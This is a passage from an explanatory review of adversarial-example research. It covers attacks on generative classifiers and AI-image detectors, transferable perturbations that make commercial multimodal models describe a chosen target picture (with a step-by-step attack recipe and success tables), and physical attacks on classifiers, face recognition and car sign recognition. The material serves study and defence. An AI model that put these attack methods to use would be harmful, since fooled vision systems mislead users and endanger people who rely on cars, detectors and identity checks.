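To fix this, they perturbed the real photographs with PGD before showing them to the discriminator. They then trained the class output further on perturbed real and generated pictures, and attacked it. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 57.4 percent of pictures correctly after changes of about 5/255, compared with 53.7 percent for the same network trained on perturbed photographs without a GAN. On 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, it labelled 32.4 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 13.7 percent after changes of about 4/255.

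The generated pictures helped somewhat, but PGD still caused many errors in a discriminator trained to resist it. Liu and Hsieh counted any wrong label, so their figures do not show how often an attacker could have forced a chosen label such as "dog". Their networks are also small and date from 2018.

### Choosing the class that best explains the picture

A generative classifier has no separate network that maps pictures to labels. It uses a generative model for each class and picks the class whose model makes the picture most probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y for a picture x is

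p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x | y) is the probability of the picture x under the model for class y, and p(y) is the share of the data in that class. A standard GAN can generate pictures but does not compute p(x | y), so researchers have mostly used VAEs and, more recently, diffusion models.

Suppose the logarithm of p(x | y) p(y) is −1,000 for "cat" and −1,003 for "dog". The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 95 percent. An attacker adds noise until the two values are −1,250 and −1,245. The classifier now gives "dog" a probability of 99 percent, although the picture has become extremely improbable under both models. If genuine dog photographs usually have values around −1,000, the system can reject the altered picture.

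Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built such classifiers from VAEs and proposed this kind of rejection. They argued that if a classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog", either the picture is ambiguous or a perfect generative model would give it an unusually low score as a dog.

On all ten CIFAR-10 labels, the purely generative VAEs were right less than half the time even without an attack, so the main test on photographs used only two labels, airplane and frog, which makes every error a targeted success. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the pixel range, which is a large amount, and the best of four designs still labelled 65.6 percent of the pictures correctly. Adding momentum to PGD reduced this to 37.6 percent. On digits, with changes of up to 0.3, adding momentum reduced the best design's accuracy from 30.8 to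 5.0 percent.

Ordinary classifiers generally did worse in the same tests, so Li and colleagues concluded that generative ones were more robust to the attacks of the time, but they did not claim robustness to all attacks. The rejection test was less convincing because, on airplanes and frogs, it failed to catch attacks at 0.1, even though people could see the changes.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then presented new attacks on thirteen published defences, including this one. The attacks circumvented all thirteen and reduced accuracy substantially below what the original papers had reported. The attack on the generative classifier focused on its most important components and changed the quantity being optimised.

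Low probability was also an unreliable sign of an attack. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) found that attackers needed larger changes to fool generative classifiers than ordinary ones, but that the altered pictures could end up in a region of especially high confidence. This seemed to offset the effect of the added noise, so the pictures looked typical overall. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) likewise notes that existing models of this kind do not reliably give adversarial pictures a low probability. To address this, it trained the generative classifier against attacks, which made it about as accurate as ordinary classifiers trained to resist them, and more accurate for large perturbations.

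Researchers have since revived the idea with stronger generative models. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) turns one diffusion model into a classifier for all ten CIFAR-10 labels. The attacks required so much computation that the test was limited to 512 pictures. The main attack designed for this defence used an approximate gradient, because the exact one required second derivatives, and a weak gradient can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how earlier tests overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences, mainly those that clean pictures, and names randomness and the computation needed for full gradients as obstacles. So there is good evidence against the VAE-based classifiers of 2018, but the robustness of their diffusion-based successors is less certain.

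### Generated pictures labelled "real"

Detectors of AI-generated images do the same job as a GAN's discriminator, but on images from generators they were not trained alongside. They have only two labels, so any fake they mislabel is labelled "real".

Many detectors of generated pictures pass a picture through a generative model and measure how much it changes, because a generated picture usually changes less than a photograph. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors with full access, using pictures from four diffusion-type generators. The detectors lost nearly all their accuracy. Perturbations made for one detector also disrupted others that worked differently or were trained on another generator's pictures.

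Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained a network to alter fakes in a single pass, as AdvGAN does with photographs. When the network had access to the detector during training, the detector's recall, the share of generated pictures it catches, collapsed. Researchers have therefore shown this failure on recent generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, as well as on digits and small faces. Without that access, success depended on both the detector and the generator that made the fake, so a detector that holds up on one generator's pictures may still fail on another's.

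## Tests on commercial models that describe images

Multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini take a picture and a written request and answer in sentences. Given a cat photograph and the request "Describe this image", one might answer "a grey cat asleep on a windowsill". Such a model has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker has no "dog" logit to raise. Their developers also keep the models' parameters secret. In 2026, several research groups nevertheless got these models to describe things the pictures did not show.

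### Aiming at a picture instead of a label

In most multimodal models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, and a language model uses these features and the user's request to write an answer. The attacker chooses a target picture, such as a dog on a beach, and alters a photograph of a cat until the encoder gives it features close to the target's. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues did the same to a VAE-GAN, but there a decoder turned the features into an image.

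With E for the encoder, xₜ for the target picture and the other symbols as before, the attacker solves

maximise cos( E(x′), E(xₜ) ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, (1, 0) for the cat photograph and (0, 1) for the dog photograph, so their cosine is 0. If the attacker changes the cat photograph's features to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine with the dog photograph rises to 0.8, and the cosine with the original falls to 0.6. Real encoders output hundreds of numbers for the whole picture and hundreds more for each small patch of it.

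The attacker cannot calculate this for a closed model, so he uses open encoders as surrogates. A closed model's encoder may represent dogs much as CLIP does if it also learned from captioned pictures. As with classifiers, several surrogates work better than one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used one CLIP encoder instead of three, and their success rate fell from 44.5 to 6 percent on GPT-5.4, from 76.8 to 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8 to 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash.

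### The October 2026 study

The highest success rates on recent models come from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, works as follows:

1. Make five copies of the current picture, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original, and multiply the red, green and blue values by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5.
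2. Pass each copy and the target picture through five open models: three versions of CLIP, a vision model that learned from pictures without captions, and a small multimodal model.
3. Compare the features of the whole pictures. Then sort each picture's patch features into ten groups and match the groups between the two pictures, with looser matching for groups that have no good counterpart.
4. Average the gradients over the copies and take a PGD step of 1/255 towards higher similarity, within a budget of 16/255.
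5. Repeat from step 1, for 300 steps in all.

In a test on 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 67.5 percent without the changes in brightness and colour, and to 69.2 percent without the matching of patch groups. Jia and colleagues also prove that this kind of matching helps on an unseen model if that model's gradients meet certain conditions, but they acknowledge that the proof does not establish whether any closed model meets them.

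For the main test, they took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and gave each a random target picture from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Each commercial model described the altered photograph and the target in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

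In August 2026 they ran this test on five recent models. The table compares their attack with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method. Li, Xu and colleagues introduced MPCAttack in March 2026 in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
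| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Most of the 21.5-point lead comes from the three GPT models. On Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the older attack was nearly as good as the newer one.

IAU-FOA averaged 75.0 percent on six earlier commercial models. But Jia and colleagues had chosen some of the attack's settings by checking which worked best on those same models, so the five newer models are the fairer test.

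### Earlier versions of the same models

Newer versions of a model are sometimes easier to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 1,000 pairs with a budget of 16/255. It succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 (60.8 percent) than on the older GPT-4o (92.5 percent), but more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5 percent) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2 percent). Yuan and colleagues, also in May 2026, reported success rates of 46.9 percent for GPT-5.2, 44.5 percent for GPT-5.4, 72.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

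In Li and colleagues' tests, MPCAttack got Claude 3.5 to describe the target for only 8.2 percent of pictures, compared with 88.0 percent for GPT-5. The attack succeeded more often against Claude 3.5 when it only had to make the description wrong. In that untargeted test, the model's description no longer matched the original picture in 66.7 percent of cases. When Wang and colleagues ran MPCAttack on Claude 4.6, the attack reached the target 67.1 percent of the time.

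The measurements are fairly repeatable. Three of these papers ran an earlier attack, M-Attack-v2, on GPT-5.4 and reported 36.9, 37.9 and 38.3 percent. Two of the papers share an author, and all three used the same kind of automatic scoring, so any fault in that scoring would affect all three results.

### Smaller changes, longer reasoning and filtered pictures

All these studies allow changes of up to 16/255, twice the limit in many tests on classifiers. Yuan and colleagues tested four limits on 100 pairs. Averaged across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, their attack succeeded 4.0 percent of the time at 4/255, 28.3 percent at 8/255, 60.0 percent at 16/255 and 80.0 percent at 32/255. Claims about commercial models therefore depend heavily on whether people overlook a change of 16/255.

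Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. With reasoning, the attack success rate was 46.1 percent on GPT-5.4, 74.0 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, all within three points of the rates without it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the error arises when the model perceives the picture, so further reasoning starts from wrong visual evidence.

Yuan and colleagues applied three simple filters to their altered pictures before sending them to the same three models, and only one helped. The average was 61 percent after JPEG compression and 68 percent after cropping the edges. A slight blur cut the average to 18 percent and the figure for GPT-5.4 to 3 percent.

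Jia and colleagues tested six defences on 100 pairs and the six earlier commercial models. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time. The success rate was 80.3 percent after JPEG compression and 60.5 percent after a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. DISCO, a network trained to remove adversarial changes from the picture, was the most effective defence and lowered the rate to 58.7 percent. These rates are probably somewhat high, because the undefended attack succeeded on only 75.0 percent of the full 1,000 pairs.

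None of these filters was tested against an attack designed to get around it, such as one that blurs the copies during the search, so the 18 percent figure may not hold against an attacker who knows about the filter. A company would also have to check how much detail the filter removes from users' ordinary pictures.

### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks so far need hundreds of steps for every picture. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for one universal perturbation for each target, such as a cat, as Poursaeed and colleagues had done for a classifier.

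They chose 100 target pictures. For each one, they optimised a perturbation on 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. To make this easier, they first trained a common starting perturbation on many targets, then adapted it to each one. On the new photographs, the finished perturbations succeeded 61.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 56.7 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9 percent on Claude 4.5. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack, an earlier method for single pictures, succeeded on 93.0 percent of the photographs it had been optimised on but only 3.3 percent of the new ones.

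Success on new photographs depends heavily on the variety of photographs used in the search. On GPT-4o, it fell from 61.7 to 9.0 percent when the search used two photographs instead of 20. Lu and colleagues counted any similarity score above 0.3 as a success, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other studies.

### How similar is similar enough?

The scoring instructions for GPT-4o describe a score of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. A score of 1 means that the descriptions are nearly identical in meaning. Yuan and colleagues report their results at four thresholds:

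| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

The same pictures and answers give a success rate of 75 percent or 4 percent on GPT-5.4, depending on the threshold. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, their rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8 to 40.8 percent, so about a third of their successes had scored between those two thresholds.

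A similarity threshold of 0.9 is too strict for testing whether a model describes a cat as a dog. "A brown dog running on a beach" and "a small dog resting in the sand" might well score below 0.9, although both describe a dog. But a low threshold may accept descriptions that share only a setting.

At a threshold of 0.5, unrelated descriptions rarely pass by chance. COA, a weak attack that Jia and colleagues tested, had an average success rate of only 0.1 percent on the six earlier commercial models under the same scoring. Successful pairs were also hardly more alike at the start than failed ones, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 compared with 0.466. The high success rates at 0.5 therefore reflect a real shift in the descriptions towards the chosen picture.

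Counting shared nouns gives a partial check on the similarity score. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns naming the main subjects of each target description, then looked for those nouns or their synonyms in the description of the altered picture. On 100 pairs with GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared in 73 percent of descriptions, most of the nouns in 52 percent and all of them in 20 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92, 76 and 28 percent. A match on one noun is weak evidence if the noun is "man" or "table", which can appear in many unrelated photographs.

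The reference description may matter as much as the threshold. Li and colleagues averaged 63.4 percent targeted success on four commercial models when each model wrote its own description of the target. The average was only 19.1 percent on Flickr30K, a different collection of photographs for which people wrote the captions, although success on Claude 3.5 rose from 8.2 to 15.5 percent. They point out that each Flickr30K photograph has five captions from different perspectives, which a single answer may not cover. Because the photographs changed along with the captions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human captions.

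### Is this a cat called a dog?

A model can recognise the cat in the original image and still receive a high similarity score. Under the scoring instructions, GPT-4o should reward a shared subject or setting and should not penalise extra information that does not contradict the other description. If the target shows a dog on a sofa, the answer "a dog and a cat on a sofa" could therefore pass. At Lu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, "a cat on a sofa" might pass too, because it is related to the target.

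The random pairs also include few cases as close as cat and dog. The two animals share fur, four legs and typical surroundings, which might make it easier to get a cat described as a dog than as a clock tower. But the encoders may separate cats and dogs especially well because so many captions name them. An average over random pairs does not show which effect is stronger.

A direct test would pair cat photographs with dog photographs, ask the model which animal it sees, and count only answers that name a dog and no cat. People would also have to confirm that each altered picture still shows a cat. The models may behave differently when they answer a specific question than when they write a general description. Yuan and colleagues leave question answering and longer conversations to future work.

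## Printed objects, commercial cars and reports of real attacks

In every attack described so far, the attacker gives the model a digital file and controls the exact value of each pixel. To attack a model that gets its images from a camera, the attacker has to print the change, attach it to an object and accept whatever distance, angle and light the camera gets.

### Why a printed perturbation often fails

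labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) shows a photograph of a tabby cat that the research group altered until Inception v3 labelled it "guacamole". After a slight rotation of the altered picture, the classifier labelled it "tabby cat" again.

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how this can happen. A change of 8/255 was more than enough to turn "cat" into "dog" because every value moved in the direction given by the sign of its own weight. If the picture then shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight instead. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half the changes now push towards "cat", and the perturbation typically has no more effect than random noise.

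*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists other problems that printing adds for attacks on road signs. A camera may not register very small changes, and a printer reproduces colours inaccurately. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees and buildings behind it, and this background changes as the car approaches.

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some perturbed pictures still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed roughly straight on with a phone. It was still unclear whether a perturbation could also work across large changes of viewpoint.

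### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the camera's effects in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

maximise E[ log p(t | g(x′)) ] − λ E[ d( g(x′), g(x) ) ]

Here g is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation, a zoom or a change in lighting, and E is the average over many such transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label t in the transformed picture. The second penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original pictures after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

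Suppose a cat photograph has only three views. One perturbation gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from either side, so its average log-probability is −3.07. Another gives 0.6 from all three views, for an average of −0.51. An ordinary attack optimized for only the front view would select the first perturbation, while EOT would select the second.

For a solid object, the attacker adjusts the texture, the pattern of colours on its surface. Each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient can pass from the view back to the texture. Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over 40 views at each step, varying the camera distance, the object's position and rotation, the lighting and the background colour. For objects they intended to print, they also simulated camera noise and colour errors in the printing.

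### The turtle labelled "rifle"

The researchers first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target label. Inception v3 gave the target label an average of 96.4 percent of the time over 1,000 random transformations per picture. The average was 83.4 percent for 200 simulated objects, made from ten 3D models with 20 targets each, though the rate was much lower for some of them.

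They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be labelled "rifle" and a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. In its announcement, labsix says the classifier labels the turtle "rifle" at every viewpoint, which overstates the measured result.

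Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of transformations, and that 3D objects generally need a larger one than flat pictures. Their results for printed objects come from only two objects and one classifier, to which they had full access.

### A sticker that outcompetes the cat

The turtle's texture was meant to look like an ordinary turtle's. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that requirement and designed a conspicuous sticker, or patch, to place beside any object. If A(p, x, l, g) is photograph x with patch p added at location l after transformation g, the patch solves

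maximise E[ log p(t | A(p, x, l, g)) ]

The average covers photographs as well as locations and transformations, so the same patch should work in any scene. In the main demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. The 99 percent is the classifier's confidence in one photograph, not a success rate. The researchers measured success in digital tests, separately for each patch size, by inserting the patch at random locations in 400 photographs. The patches succeeded far more often than a picture of an actual toaster.

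Brown and colleagues believe the attack exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most prominent item. A toaster patch beside a cat leaves the cat unchanged but gives the classifier a more prominent item to label. The patch had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

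### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. Their objective, in the notation used here, is

minimise λ ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + E[ J( x + T(M·δ), t ) ]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, N penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce, and T aligns the stickers with the sign in each photograph x. Some of the photographs are real ones, taken at various distances and angles, because simulated views may miss some physical effects. The researchers decided where to put the stickers by first computing a perturbation for the whole sign and noting where it was concentrated.

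They tested the printed results from fixed positions and, for stop signs, from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour.

| Object and change | Classifier | Target label | Success from fixed positions | Success while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | US signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | US signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
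| Stop sign, graffiti lettering | US signs | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | German signs, with US stop signs | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Microwave, one sticker | Inception v3 | phone | 90% | – |
| Coffee mug, one sticker | Inception v3 | cash machine | 71.4% | – |

Each rate from a fixed position is based on 10 to 15 photographs. Eykholt and colleagues had also built both sign classifiers, had full access to them, and cropped every photograph by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in view, average success with the abstract stickers fell to 70 percent on the US classifier and 60 percent on the German one.

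Cars mostly use detectors, which receive the whole scene rather than a hand-cropped sign and have to find the sign as well as label it. A 2017 reply was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues answered by improving their attack, and reported that the new version fooled a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes this disagreement and notes that attacks that work on digital pictures often fail in the physical world.

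### Eyeglass frames from a GAN

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) describe an attempt to make glasses that look ordinary to onlookers but cause face recognition to identify the wearer as someone else. They could not write a formula for what ordinary glasses look like, so they used a GAN to learn it from examples.

They collected 8,340 pictures of real eyeglasses and transferred the colours and patterns to frames of a single shape. They then trained a GAN on these frames until its generator could turn a latent vector of 25 numbers into a realistic design. The attack continues this training with a face-recognition network added:

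1. The generator produces a batch of frames, and the software places them on photographs of the attacker's face.
2. The discriminator judges whether the frames look like real designs, and its gradient pushes the generator towards realism.
3. The face-recognition network, whose weights stay fixed, scores the faces. Its gradient pushes the generator towards frames that raise the probability of the target person and lower everyone else's.
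4. The method scales the two gradients to the same size and averages them, with a weight of 0.25 on realism and 0.75 on fooling the network. The result updates the generator.

For the physical test, the researchers trained on 45 photographs of each attacker in various head positions. They printed the best of 48 generated designs on glossy paper, glued it to 3D-printed frames and filmed the wearer moving their head. Three members of the team tried this against four networks, two that recognised 10 people and two that recognised 143.

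The networks classified the wearer as the target in 3 to 100 percent of the video frames, depending on the wearer, the target and the network. One network classified a wearer as Brad Pitt in every frame, and an attempt with Daniel Radcliffe as the target worked in 3 percent. The average over the twelve combinations was 68 percent, compared with 31 percent for the team's earlier method without a GAN.

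These figures overstate how freely an attacker can choose whom to impersonate. In eight of the twelve combinations, an attempt failed, often because the design used colours too extreme to print, and the researchers picked another target at random. Many matches were also weak, and the average fell to 37 percent when the system accepted only those above a threshold chosen to limit false matches. Merely avoiding recognition was much easier and worked in 81 to 100 percent of frames.

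### Tests on commercial cars

All these attackers had full access to the network, which neither a car's owner nor an outsider has. Wang, Xie and colleagues made the first large measurement of physical attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented cars of four models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure.

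The researchers tested hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the car from showing the sign to the driver at all. They recreated three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and used two open detectors to compute the stickers. They used stop signs and 25-mph signs, counted only those each car could recognise, and ran each of the resulting 30 combinations three times.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer to other models. Both successes involved stickers on the stop sign with the same car, and the same methods failed on the speed-limit sign with that car. The recreated attacks did about as well as the originals or better in the researchers' laboratory checks, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

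One cause may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten independent moments and the attack works 90 percent of the time at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35 percent of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so even a 10 percent chance at each of the ten moments gives it a 65 percent chance of success.

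Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. The tests took place in bright sunshine at 5 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

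The study did not test any car against an attack with a chosen label. To make a car with memory treat a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", an attacker would have to hide the stop sign at every moment and also get the car to detect the false sign at least once. The 6.7 percent figure is therefore little direct evidence about chosen labels, though nearly every attempt failed even at hiding the sign. The best evidence that a commercial product can be made to give a chosen label still comes from digital attacks, such as the one that made Google Cloud Vision label the skiers "dog".

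### Field evidence from 2026

The most prominent field test of 2026 was also a hiding attack. At the Def Con hacking conference in August, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in an AI-generated pattern past a Flock camera, which reads licence plates and identifies vehicles. Carscoops (2026), in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota...*, reports that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as one. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests beforehand. This was a single drive, reported by the person who designed the wrap, and it did not show that a pattern could make the camera report a chosen wrong label, such as a bus.

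There is less evidence of attacks that force a chosen label on the road. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) cites a recent review of attacks on car vision, including one that uses a flashlight to make the system read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. That would be a targeted attack, but the post doesn't give a success rate or name a commercial car it worked on.

### What attackers have been seen doing

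Researchers staged all these tests. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines how people attack machine-learning systems for gain. Only one of its three industry cases documents attacks by such people.

That case involves a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake login pages that imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 with uncertain results to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then looked for the cause of each.

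The phishing pages used simple tricks. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it, and others left out the logo or the name. Some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures, and none requires computing a gradient. When the detector labels a phishing page harmless, it also gives the page the label the attacker wanted.

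Another case, Facebook's defence against spam, suggests why attackers may not bother with perturbations. The system checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before a spammer's picture reaches the image classifier. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check caught the post, so he does not get the clear feedback that a query attack relies on.

The remaining case was a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries but took all 42 days of the competition and relied on their knowledge of web pages. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Counting queries, as most academic papers do, can therefore be a misleading way to measure the effort an attack takes.

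### Would an attacker need a small perturbation?

Four years before the phishing study, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual research problem does not match what attackers need. In most papers, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

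Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video, because viewers tolerate it. A spammer can create a picture from scratch. Someone who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A good prosthetic disguise may be better than printed glasses for an attacker who has to impersonate a particular person at a guarded door, because it could fool the guard as well as the camera.

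Some of these examples are more convincing against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. Knocking over a stop sign removes it but does not make a car detect a "Speed Limit 45" sign. Gilmer and colleagues also address targeted attacks, noting that an attacker could cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign.

There are two main replies. Carlini and colleagues argue that small perturbations remain a useful test even if real attackers do not keep to them. Sharif and colleagues argue that inconspicuousness matters where people watch the cameras, as at some airports. Their argument holds if guards only look for odd behaviour, but not if the guards compare the wearer's face with the match on the screen.

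Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, took the argument further in 2025. They maintain that most companies should not pay for a robust model, meaning one built to resist adversarial examples. Such a model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust, the two models break even, before training costs, when

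z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to use the system, retraining the model regularly and checking a random sample of its answers.

The formula assumes that an error caused by an attacker costs the same as any other. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that it may cost far more, such as when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. If it costs ten times as much, their model gives a break-even accuracy of about 86.3 percent instead of 94.05, which makes a robust model much easier to justify. They also make exceptions for companies whose model or data has been stolen, and for products such as antivirus software that attackers can take apart on their own computers.

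Their case also relies on attacks being much weaker without full access, and they cite success rates of 33 percent or less when attackers have imperfect knowledge. More recent results are less reassuring. The attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded more than half the time on closed commercial models. But it sent digital files to models that describe images, and a company's classifier is harder for attackers to reach if it sees only camera pictures.

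### Why few reports do not prove few attacks

Public records contain few cases of real attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports. Two matched the keyword "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". For their 2025 paper, Raff and colleagues reviewed the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. Eight cases remained after they removed those that had no further documentation or involved only human effort. Many supposedly real cases were academic demonstrations, or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company before anyone was known to have exploited them.

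A database can include only attacks that somebody recognised and made public. A misread sign or a wrongly accepted face looks like the many mistakes that classifiers make without any attacker. A company that discovers an attack may have good reasons not to disclose it. Keyword searches also miss incidents that journalists described in other words.

The phishing study could similarly have missed some attacks. Its 100 pages came from those that the detector was uncertain about, but a successful Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ makes a model confidently wrong. The detector would have labelled such a page harmless and never sent it to an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they cannot be certain how any page was made. A blurred logo could in principle come from a gradient method, and they would have to ask the attacker to rule that out.

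Still, the phishing pages are direct evidence that simple tricks work, so attackers have little reason to use harder ones. They will have more reason to as defenders learn to catch blurred and cropped logos, or as software makes gradient attacks easier to run. It is unclear from the incident counts whether attackers have already started to switch, because the counts don't include an estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed.

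## Experiments with human observers

Most of the studies so far assume that people who look at an altered photograph of a cat still see a cat, because the change is small. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by showing people pictures altered to fool networks and asking what they see.

### Glimpses of 63 milliseconds

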